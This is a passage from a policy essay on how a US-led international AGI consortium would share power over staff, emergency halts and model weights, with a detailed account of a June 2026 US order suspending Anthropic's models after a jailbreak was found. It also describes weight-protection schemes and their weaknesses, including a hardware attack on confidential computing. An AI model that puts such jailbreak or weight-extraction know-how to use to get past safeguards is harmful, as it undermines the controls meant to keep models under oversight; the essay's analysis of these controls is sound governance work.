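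Clark's authority had limits. That June he wanted NATO troops to block the runway at Pristina airport, which Russian soldiers had reached first. Mike Jackson, the British general in charge on the ground, refused. London backed him, and Washington did not press the order. Holding that post gave a partner's officer more influence over the outcome than a vote could have.

By custom, Washington chooses the IMF's first deputy managing director, who does not also hold a US government job. Every first deputy since the IMF created the post in 1994 has been an American citizen, while the managing director has always been a European. The first deputy owes loyalty only to the IMF and may well honour that, but also helps manage the staff's confidential negotiations with borrowers. Stanley Fischer was first deputy when the US Treasury telephoned him during the Mexican crisis.

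In an AGI consortium, the equivalent of NATO's commander would be a head of security who also worked for an American intelligence agency. This person could learn of a threat as an American official, bar partners' staff from the weights compartment as a project official, and tell the board that the reason was secret. Forethought's list of major decisions gives partners a say in which company builds the AI, but not in whom that company employs. Staffing matters even more under plans such as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which would let technical staff as well as leaders call an emergency pause, because a leading state that chose the technical staff would also influence who could call one.

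### Sharing the decision without letting in spies

Partners could ask for a joint clearance board, on which officials from several states would judge every candidate. Intelligence agencies would reasonably resist, because explaining their objections to a candidate might expose their sources. American officials who knew that a Korean engineer had met a Chinese agent, for example, would rather refuse the engineer without explanation than risk revealing how they knew. Partners' agencies would have the same concern.

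Leaving each state to clear its own people is also risky. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging Soviet spy in the wartime atomic bomb project, was a German refugee with British citizenship, and Britain had vouched for him. But a rule admitting only Americans would not have kept out every spy, because several of the others were American, as Belfield points out.

A nationality rule would also exclude many of the people the project needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that a double-digit percentage of AI companies' researchers are Chinese nationals, and expects that many others would struggle to get a clearance. American companies cannot lawfully turn away non-citizens on their own initiative, so a strict rule would have to come from the government.

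Smaller teams may do more for security than stricter nationality rules. Suppose each member of a 200-person weights team independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being a spy. The chance of at least one spy is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent. If excluding foreigners halved each person's risk, that chance would fall to about 10 percent. Cutting the team to 50 people of any nationality would reduce it to about 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, and the risks would not be independent if a state ran a recruitment campaign, but the example shows that a security argument for small teams does not by itself justify limiting them to Americans.

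A workable compromise would let each state clear its own nationals and let the host object. The host would have to explain its objection to a small panel of cleared lawyers from several member states, and the objection would lapse after 30 days unless the panel upheld it. The UN Security Council has accepted a similar arrangement for its al-Qaida sanctions list, which also rests partly on secret intelligence. Since 2011, if the independent ombudsperson recommends removing someone, that person comes off the list unless the sanctions committee unanimously decides to keep them on it or one of its members takes the case to the full Council. Washington might accept such a panel for routine cases. It would probably insist on suspending people immediately while the panel deliberated, which could keep them out of their posts for 30 days, a long time in a crisis.

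Quotas are simpler. A charter could provide that no state may supply more than half of any team in the table above. A quota does not stop the leading state from choosing foreigners it likes, and small members such as New Zealand might struggle to fill their places, but it would still put people from partner states on every team.

A consortium could make better use of foreign staff by putting them on mixed shifts and requiring two people from different states to approve any copying of the weights. Armed forces already require two people to be present for sensitive work on nuclear weapons. The rule would protect against a lone spy of any nationality, and at least one partner government could hear of an American seizure within minutes instead of days. Guards could still escort the foreign staff out of the building, so the rule would not stop a seizure unless copying also required a key that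 those staff held and the guards could not take from them.

Partners should also try to bar the head of security from holding a second job with a member government, and to appoint a deputy from another state who has the same access. The American government would probably resist the ban more than the deputy, since NATO's commander already has a European deputy.

### The forecast for staff

American officials would run the security system at the American sites. They could cancel a badge in seconds and keep their reasons secret. They would need no pretext, because cancelling a badge would be a security measure. Refusing one engineer would also do little damage to trust in them, which makes this form of control easier to use in ordinary years than seizing the data centres.

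Partners' citizens would probably hold visible posts, such as chair of the board or deputy director, and do much of the ordinary research, while Americans would fill most places on the weights and monitoring teams and head the security office. Washington would rarely need to override decisions, because the Americans in those posts would mostly share its view of the risks. In a crisis, it would suspend foreign staff from the weights compartment before informing the board. Stone's theory fits this pattern better than Ikenberry's, although Stone would expect the suspension to end with the crisis. Even a short suspension could do lasting harm, because partners' engineers who had missed a few months of fast-moving work might no longer be able to run the system without help.

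The need for talent would create pressure in the other direction. If partner governments or engineers threatened to leave, an American government that feared a rival would have reason to relent, because losing them would slow the project. That leverage will shrink if AI takes over more of the research.

The most useful figure to watch is the share of partners' nationals at each level of access. If they make up 40 percent of all staff but only 10 percent of the people who can access the weights, the forecast is probably right, though some of the gap could reflect who has the relevant experience. Other indicators are waiting times, especially if partners' nationals wait months for access that Americans get in weeks, and the career of the head of security before and after the appointment. The forecast would look wrong if the panel overturned an American objection to an engineer and the engineer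 started work the following week, or if a Dutch or Japanese manager ran the weights team at a site in Texas and kept the job through a crisis.

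## Emergency authority over deployment

Stone expects a leading state to take control when its stakes are high and time is short, as he argues the United States did at the IMF when allies ran out of money. A finished AI model could create such a crisis within hours. Its operators might have to decide whether to switch it off after a report that it is helping hackers break into banks, or that a rival state has stolen it. A board of nine governments would have to reach its members, explain a technical report to ministers and hold a vote. The United States already has the testing staff and intelligence agencies, and its laws allow one cabinet secretary to give a company an order the same day.

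A charter clause that simply permitted "emergency measures" would run together three powers that carry different risks for partners.

| Power | What the state does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Stops some or all people from using a model | Authority over the company that runs it |
| Release | Puts a model to use before the consortium has approved it | The weights, enough compute and people willing to run it |
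| Exempt | Keeps using a model that others have lost | A halt that applies only to others |

Allowing a state to halt deployment is fairly safe if the halt applies to everyone, because the state that orders it also loses access to the model. But a halt with an exemption can put the leading state ahead of its partners while its officials describe the halt as a safety measure.

### The order of 12 June 2026

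Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public with strict safeguards against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that use it to find and repair flaws in their software. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had both helped to test Fable's safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the launch, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

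Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak, meaning a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reconstruct what followed. On Thursday Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to the Treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. By ten o'clock, three in the morning in London, both models were offline, so a board member there could have slept through everything from the letter's arrival to the shutdown.

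News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter, in which Lutnick told Anthropic that "until further notice" it needed a licence before releasing either model to any foreign person anywhere. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, although Lutnick had not told it to cut off Americans.

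Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He gave no technical details, and officials described the jailbreak to Anthropic only orally. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly argued that the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

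Distrust had also built up beforehand. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. According to a Washington Post report recounted by Herrera and Nolan, officials had approved 111 organisations for Mythos and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable went on sale.

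Anthropic objected that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. The jailbreak had turned up a few minor flaws that were already known. The company thought perfect resistance to jailbreaks was probably impossible, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop them all from releasing new models. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent procedure set out in law.

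Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that two weeks of further work showed several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its small Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and the government has not published evidence that would let outsiders check them against its account. Partner governments would have much the same difficulty checking Washington's reasons if it halted a consortium's model on secret grounds.

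### What allies asked for and got

Britain had helped to test Fable but still lost access to it. Keir Starmer's government spent the following weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, just before he met Donald Trump at the G7 summit in Évian, France. One unnamed source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, and none followed. Officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone than for chosen allies, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*.

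On 15 June, at the summit's opening dinner, several delegations discussed a different idea with Lutnick, which was to give "trusted partners" access. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that these partners could be countries or companies (*Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). Eleven days later Lutnick used the same phrase in a letter restoring access to Mythos 5, but he applied it to more than a hundred companies and federal agencies in the United States (Bove (2026), *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). He also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again, presumably because the company needed them. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios (2026), *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*).

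Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In return Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models for testing, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for the government's research priorities. Since July officials have gone further by approving who may use some new models.

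The European Union waited longer for access to Mythos. Anthropic offered it the model in early June but withdrew the offer days later because of the order, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). On 1 July, after the controls had ended, a Commission spokesman was still looking forward to further talks about access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

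The allies did little to punish Washington. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". Yet in late June, while the controls were still in force, the EU and several European governments signed up to Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for AI. They had no equal model of their own, so their outside option in the earlier calculation was low, and they could put up with an override they resented. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, expects a slower penalty as other countries look for AI that Washington cannot withdraw.

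### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions Lutnick relied on. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the Commerce Department to tell a particular company, by private letter, that it needs a licence because its product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries. The department had often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never to keep a product from every foreigner.

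Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. The department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is generally not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that members thought it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that a user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or source code. The department could still argue that access leaks the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on millions of those answers. Rozenshtein thought the order legally plausible but noted that no standard governed it, and he wanted Congress to write one.

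No court settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). On 18 June, two members of Congress from each party had asked what evidence Lutnick had and who would decide when to lift the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They requested an answer by 26 June, two weeks after the models went offline.

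The department did not need agreement inside the government either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs its export control office, told a House committee in July that, unlike ordinary licence applications, such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. S&P Global (2026) reported that he denied a phone call had caused the order and said companies now knew his office had "tools at our disposal". Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that ten days before the order, the White House had set up a voluntary procedure for reviewing new models and disclaimed compulsory licensing. In Stone's terms this was an override, because one member of the cabinet set aside the normal procedure for 18 days.

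### From one company to a treaty body

Anthropic is an American company with no treaty protecting it, and it was already fighting the administration in court. A consortium partly owned by Japan, Germany and Britain would have diplomats and perhaps legal immunity on its side, and a president would be more reluctant to offend its owners. The order was also probably not aimed at allies, since Americans lost the models as well. Christakis (2026) argues in *The Anthropic episode* that Europeans should not interpret it as a deliberate kill switch against them.

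Other features of the case would carry over easily. Lutnick's successor could write to the company hired to run the consortium's models without contacting the consortium. The company's managers would face prosecution if they ignored the letter, but only a contract dispute if they obeyed it.

A consortium would also know exactly who its users were, and would probably identify them by government. Americans went without Fable only because Anthropic did not know its users' nationality. If it had known, it could have carried out the letter as written, and American agencies would have kept both models while allied agencies lost them. Chatham House mentions reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos against foreign adversaries, so an exemption for American agencies could be very valuable.

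### Other American emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company fill government orders ahead of its other customers' orders. In March 2020 Trump invoked it to get ventilators from General Motors. In AI, the Act would be most useful for forcing a company to run a model for the Pentagon before the consortium had approved its release. The Act also protects a company from damages if obeying makes it break another contract, so the consortium would have little chance of compensation in an American court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to remove the company's limits on military use of its models.

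The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 could do more to halt a model. Once the president has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat, the act allows him to freeze dealings in property in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. That power would cover a model in which Japan and Germany held shares, though it might not cover one owned by a purely American company. Joint ownership, which is meant to give partners a say, would therefore also expose the project to one more American statute.

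The 1977 Act does not let the president block "informational materials", which might cover a model's answers. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the Act is a weaker basis for the June order than export law. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act does not authorise tariffs, about a year after Trump first used it to impose them.

In 2025 Trump used the Act to sanction officials of the International Criminal Court, a treaty body whose members include most American allies. The sanctioned judges included a Canadian and a Frenchman. The United States has never joined the court, so it was punishing an organisation from outside. It would have more to lose by sanctioning a project it had helped to fund, though more of that project would also be within its reach.

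### GPS before 2000

GPS is an older case of a state deliberately giving others a worse service than its own. Until May 2000, the US Defense Department added errors to the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability. Civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 metres, while American and allied forces with the right keys got the accurate signal. This was meant to keep enemies from using the free public signal to aim weapons.

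The United States added deliberate errors to the civilian GPS signal and exempted its own military, but this caused trouble even for the United States. During the Gulf War in 1991, the military was short of its own receivers and many soldiers carried civilian ones, so it switched the errors off. In the 1990s the US Coast Guard broadcast corrections that cancelled the errors near harbours while another part of the government continued to add them. President Clinton ended the practice on 1 May 2000, by which time the military could deny the signal over a chosen region instead.

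European governments had no say in this, and in 2002 they approved their own system, Galileo, which began service in December 2016. Partners that lost access to an AGI model might need to build a substitute much faster.

In 2007 the United States announced that it would buy its next generation of GPS satellites without the ability to add deliberate errors to the civilian signal, so no later president can restore the practice on those satellites by signing an order. That is a stronger assurance than Clinton's decision to stop adding the errors, which a successor could have reversed in a day.

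### The case for letting one state act

There are good reasons to let one state halt a model alone. A criminal who has found a serious jailbreak could use it before member states can vote, and the state with the best intelligence may be unable to explain its fears without exposing a source. Several proposals from AI developers accept the principle. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had published an essay arguing that governments should be able to block a model that outside testers find unacceptably dangerous.

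A rough calculation with invented numbers shows the limits of this argument. Suppose a report of danger has a 5 percent chance of being right, a board would need two days to meet, and two days of delay would do damage of 1,000 if the report were true. Suppose also that users lose 10 for each day without the model. Halting it at once prevents expected damage of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50, while users lose 20 by the time the board meets, so one state should act. But the state's action prevents only the damage from those first two days, because the board could then order a halt itself. If the state continues the halt alone for five days, users' losses equal the expected damage prevented. After 18 days, those losses reach 180.

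The numbers could easily be different, and a danger that might kill millions would justify almost any halt. But even then, the argument only supports letting the leading state start a halt without a vote. It is no reason to let that state decide alone how long the halt lasts, or keep the model for itself in the meantime. A halt can also do harm. More than 80 cybersecurity specialists signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the June controls, arguing that the ban made it harder to find and repair flaws.

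### Four ways to limit an emergency

**Expiry dates.** A charter could make any one-state halt lapse after 72 hours, which would have ended the June order on Monday evening. But the state might simply renew the halt. Under American law a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president extends it, and presidents have extended the one that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 more than forty times. Officials can also argue that the limit does not apply. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits unauthorised military action to 60 days, plus up to 30 for withdrawal, but in 2011 the Obama administration kept bombing Libya beyond both limits by arguing that the operation did not amount to "hostilities". An expiry date is therefore useful only if the state that ordered the halt cannot, on its own, renew it or reissue it under another name.

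The board could meet after a halt and vote on whether to ratify it. If the United States holds 52 percent of the votes, as Forethought proposes, it could ratify its own halt by simple majority. If members must vote to end the halt, the leading state needs only enough votes to block them. Similarly, when both houses of Congress voted in 2019 to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. The halt should instead end unless a larger majority, say two-thirds, votes to keep it. Even then, partners might approve most halts, since few ministers would want to overrule the only government that had seen the intelligence and then be blamed for an attack.

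**A quorum to restart.** Under this rule any member could stop the model, but nobody could restart it, even for their own use, until six of the nine members agreed. A state that cut off its partners' access would therefore lose its own. Of the four designs, this one deals most directly with exemptions. Like the expiring permits described earlier, it works only if the machines or the weights physically cannot be used without the other members' consent. Washington would strongly resist letting four partners keep a model switched off while a rival's models were running.

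A restart quorum also conflicts with an expiry date on the halt, because the quorum keeps the model off by default and the expiry date turns it back on. Turning it back on could be reckless if the danger is real. A drafter could avoid the conflict by applying the expiry date to unequal treatment instead of to the halt. The leading state could then cut off some users and not others for 72 hours, after which the model would have to be either on or off for every member until the board decided.

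**Joint incident teams.** Engineers and officials from several states could work permanent shifts together, see the same logs and repeat each other's tests. The closest precedent is NORAD, the command through which the United States and Canada have watched for air attack since the late 1950s. Staff from both countries serve there, and a Canadian general was running the battle staff in its operations centre on 11 September 2001. But governments that share staff may still make decisions separately. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American forces went on higher alert at once, while Canada's prime minister, John Diefenbaker, took two days to authorise the same step for Canadian forces.

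A joint team would not have stopped Lutnick, but it would have given allied governments the Amazon report on Thursday or Friday, along with their own engineers' opinion of it. Britain could then have argued about the danger instead of asking for an exemption. The gain is modest, and it is the easiest of the four for Washington to accept, because the team would also bring allied warnings to American officials sooner.

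All four designs have to overcome the threat of prosecution in the United States. A charter cannot excuse an American company from an order under American law. Congress would have to pass a law providing that emergency orders to the consortium's contractors expire on the charter's terms. Congress could later repeal that law, but a president could not do so alone.

### The forecast for emergencies

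In most emergencies, the United States would be the first to halt a consortium's model, usually by ordering the company running it to stop. It would tell partners at about the same time as the public, or a few hours earlier if they had staff on a joint team. Its own agencies would keep access or be among the first to regain it, while allies would wait days or weeks and might have to accept new conditions on the model's use. Outside emergencies, Washington would rarely need a formal order, since a contractor mindful of June 2026 would consult American officials before a release and listen to their advice.

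A forced release is less likely than a halt, but it would be harder to reverse. Such a release would most likely follow a rival's breakthrough or a large cyberattack, when American commanders would want a model that the board was still testing. Partners would find it hard to object if officials presented the release as defending them too.

Stone's theory fits the June order fairly well. The stakes rose suddenly, the government set aside its normal procedure, and after 18 days it gave back most of the control. The theory fits less well on favours to allies, because Stone found that Washington bent the IMF's rules to help allies in trouble, whereas in this case it refused its closest ally. Ikenberry's theory would predict that the allies' irritation shortened the controls, and it may have, but pressure from American companies and the administration's wish to sell American AI abroad explain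 the short duration at least as well.

If the consortium's contracts let the operator suspend service whenever American law requires it, without notifying the board, the forecast is probably right. User accounts that can be switched off by nationality would also be a sign, because they make it easy to exempt one country's users from a halt. Regular drills in which members practise halting and restarting a model together would count against the forecast, especially if American agencies lost access like everyone else. In a real emergency, partners should note who learned of the halt first and who regained access first. The forecast would be wrong if an American halt lapsed on schedule because too few members voted to extend it, and allied users regained access while Washington still objected.

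## Control of model weights and results

Even after a government halts a model, anyone with a copy of its weights can start it again elsewhere, so partners in a joint project would want a share of control over the weights. They would also want the project's other results, and the people who could withhold those are not always the ones who control the weights.

| Product | Who could withhold it | How |
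|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The company and the state that run the machines | Refuse to hand over a copy |
| Training methods | The company's engineers | Leave out the details that make a method work |
| Safety findings | The testers, and any government that can classify their reports | Send partners a summary |
| Access to the running model | The operator, or a government that can give it orders | Close accounts, delay them or offer a weaker version |
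| Written specification of how the model should behave | The company that trains the model | Publish one text and train a second version to other rules |

The consortium would probably own the model weights and results. Forethought's draft treaty gives the organisation the intellectual property in its work, including the models. Ownership would entitle members to a share of the profits and perhaps let them sue over misuse, but it would not give them a copy of the weights.

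Weights are easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 27 minutes. Training methods are harder to transfer because much of the knowledge is in engineers' heads, including what they tried and abandoned. A partner with only the weights could run the current model but might be unable to build the next one.

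Publishing the weights would end every member's power to withhold them, because developers lose control of weights once they are public (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Forethought's plan sensibly requires wide consent for such a release, but engineers could make a private copy for one government without any vote.

### Splitting the key

Forethought proposes, "if technically feasible", to encrypt the weights and divide control of them among the nine founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six agreed. A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests Shamir's Secret Sharing, a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Engineers would encrypt the large weights file with a short key and then split the key among the founders.

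A version with three people, any two of whom can recover the key, shows how the method works. Suppose the key is 7. The person who splits it picks another number at random, say 3, and gives each participant 7 plus 3 times his or her position in the list. The shares are 10, 13 and 16. The first two people see that their shares differ by 3, so they take 3 away from 10 and get 7. The first and third see a difference of 6 over two steps, which also makes 3 a step. Someone who has only the 13 learns nothing, because for any possible key there is some step that would produce 13. (Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint either.)

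Two points determine a straight line, and six points determine a curve with six unknown numbers. If each share is a point on such a curve, any six of the nine shares are enough to recover the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely. Of the 84 possible groups of six founders, 56 include the United States. The other 28 could open the file and run the model without it if they had a copy of the encrypted file and enough chips.

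The United States might well refuse that arrangement. Engineers could address its objection by encrypting the weights twice, first with a key split among the partners and then with a key that only the United States holds. But the United States could then permanently lock its partners out by declining to use its key.

Key shares protect stored weights, such as backups and models that are not in use. They don't protect weights during training, when engineers save readable copies every few hours in case of a failure. Someone has to encrypt the final file and delete the rest, and partners could not easily prove that nobody had kept a spare. Running a model also requires readable weights in the machines' memory, so after six members approve starting it, the data centre operator's staff may be able to copy it.

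If members had to approve every restart, their ministries would soon automate consent because training is interrupted so often. Meta counted 419 interruptions while training Llama 3, almost eight a day. Split keys therefore protect members better against being locked out of a model than against a custodian that keeps a copy. Partners with six key shares, the encrypted file and their own data centre could keep using the current model after a break with Washington.

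### Confidential computing in 2026

Confidential computing is meant to protect weights while a model is running. The processor encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip, and issues a signed report identifying the software it is running. Members could arrange for their key shares to be released only to a machine whose report matches software they have approved. The site's engineers would then run the model without being able to read its weights.

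Nvidia first built confidential computing into an AI chip with the H100. One benchmark study found that it slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. The H100 did not encrypt the fast links between chips, a serious gap because a large model is spread over many chips. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links, and in January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin system would protect a whole rack of 72 chips as one unit. A big training run uses many racks, so software still has to protect the traffic between racks.

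The technology can stop many remote hackers and dishonest technicians, but it is much weaker against someone who controls the building. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack named TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered secret keys from the protected areas of current Intel and AMD chips. With such keys they could forge the signed reports and make a machine appear to use Nvidia's protection when it did not. Intel and AMD do not design their products to resist physical attacks of this kind.

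A host government would have skilled engineers and physical access to the hardware. If the host were the United States, it could also order Nvidia, Intel and AMD to help, since all three are American and hold the keys that make the attestation reports trustworthy. Confidential computing would make a seizure slower and harder to hide, but partners should not count on it to stop the United States from obtaining weights held at a site in Texas.

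### The company that builds the models

Under Forethought's plan, the contractor that trained the models would hold the working copies and employ the people who know the methods. Its home state's law would bind it regardless of the charter, as the June order against Anthropic showed.

A government can also restrict a company's access to its own model by agreement. The American review procedure for new models, which officials drew up over the summer, limits employees' access to a model while the government examines it for 30 days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the company would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. If a consortium's contractor took part, American officials could be testing a jointly owned model while most of the people who made it had no access to it.

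The contractor might also follow its own interests. In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which had full legal authority to do so, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the board left. A consortium's board could likewise be forced to reverse its decision if it tried to replace a contractor whose engineers were the only people able to run the model.

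Even without revolting, the contractor could keep the best methods for its private products or write test reports that overstated the quality of its work. It could also side with the partners against Washington. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms earlier this year despite serious consequences, and a company with allied governments among its clients might be more willing to refuse. But the partners cannot count on a contractor to do this, and a company able to defy Washington could also defy them.

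Hiring a second company, preferably from a partner state, would reduce the dependence. Its engineers would have to work on the real system and know how to take it over. This would create another set of working copies and give more people access to the secrets, so the security agencies would object, with some reason.

### Anglo-American atomic cooperation, 1943 to 1958

By 1941 British scientists had gone further than the Americans in showing that an atomic bomb was possible. Roosevelt suggested a joint effort that October, but the British government was slow to take it up. By 1942 the American project was far larger than the British one. In January 1943 its managers restricted Britain to information it could use during the war, which excluded most of what the British wanted to know.

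Churchill lobbied for months, and on 19 August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information about it. Three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would sit on a joint committee in Washington. But scientists would exchange information freely only on the parts of the project where both countries were working, and the president would decide what industrial benefit Britain got after the war. At Hyde Park in September 1944 the two leaders signed a second paper, which promised that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both sides agreed to end it.

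Britain used its right of consent once, in July 1945, when it approved dropping the atomic bomb on Japan. An American committee had recommended this a month earlier, and nobody seriously expected Britain to refuse.

Both papers were secret, and Congress had seen neither. The American copy of the Hyde Park paper was misfiled, and officials could not find it. In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It forbade giving information about atomic weapons to any foreign country, with penalties up to death in the worst cases. McMahon later told Churchill that there would have been no such act had he known of the Quebec Agreement. In January 1948 Britain gave up its right of consent, and was disappointed with the limited technical information it got in return.

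By then the British government had decided to build its own bomb. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed theirs, and he and his colleagues relied on what they had learned there. Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which alarmed Washington and made allied scientists look more useful. In 1958 Congress allowed the United States to share weapon designs with allies that had made "substantial progress" on their own, and only Britain qualified. Britain soon put an American design into service, and in 2024 the two governments removed the expiry date from their sharing agreement.

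Britain regained access by showing that it could manage without it. The episode is hard to reconcile with Ikenberry's argument, because the United States cut off its closest ally during the years that provide his best evidence of restraint. It does not fit Stone's theory neatly either. Control did return, but only after twelve years, and Congress had taken it away without knowing what the president had promised.

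An AGI consortium's partners could avoid part of Britain's mistake by insisting that Congress approve the charter. They should also place as many engineers as possible in the project, since Britain could still use Penney's knowledge after the McMahon Act. But the six years Britain took to rebuild would be a very long time in AI, and a partner would also need to find the computing power.

### F-35 software and mission data

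Belfield recommends the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Eight countries helped the United States pay for the aircraft's development, and most of them now keep F-35s at their own bases, but the partners do not control the software.

Britain contributed about two billion dollars, more than any other partner. In 2006 it threatened to withdraw unless it received enough technology to operate and upgrade the aircraft independently, and George W. Bush and Tony Blair issued a joint statement promising that it would. In 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international side, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code, which engineers need to change the software. The Americans would write and distribute the upgrades.

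The F-35 also depends on mission data files, which contain the radar signals and other signatures it uses to recognise threats. With an old file, the aircraft can still fly but may fail to identify a new air defence radar. An American unit at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida produces and tests many of these files. Britain and Australia share a laboratory at the base, and Norway and Italy share another. Their staff can prepare their own files there, but they use American tools on an American base.

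Israel did not join as a development partner, but it has more freedom than most countries that did. It installs its own electronic systems and does heavy maintenance at home. This exception for an ally with strong support in Washington is consistent with Stone's argument.

Turkey had the opposite experience. It was a full partner in the F-35 programme, made hundreds of parts for the jet and said it had paid about 1.4 billion dollars. The manufacturer handed over Turkey's first jet in Texas in June 2018, but the Turkish aircraft stayed in the United States, where the pilots were training. In July 2019 Turkey took delivery of a Russian air defence system, and Washington expelled it from the programme. The jets never went to Turkey, and the US Air Force later bought them. The United States had serious grounds to worry that the Russian radar would collect data on the F-35, but Turkey would still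 have been in a stronger position if its aircraft had been on its own territory.

In March 2025, after the United States briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, several European politicians asked whether it could disable their F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's programme office answered that there was no kill switch. That is probably true, but a fleet still loses much of its value without updates and spare parts.

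A partner with a copy of the weights could adapt the model by further training without the original source code, an advantage over having an F-35. But an AI model can fall behind within months, whereas a fighter is still good with last year's software, so the partner would need the next version of the weights almost as soon as it had learned to run the current one.

### Who may use new American models

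The United States already has some influence over who gets new AI models first, though its extent is disputed. The formal basis is the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* of 2 June 2026, which set up the voluntary review procedure. The order invites developers to show their most capable models to the government up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get them, and to choose those partners together with officials. The head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

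In late June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only customers approved by the administration could use it. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) relays a report that Altman told staff the government was "approving access customer by customer". Publicly, OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part, and added that it did not want the process to become permanent. The model went on general release on 9 July.

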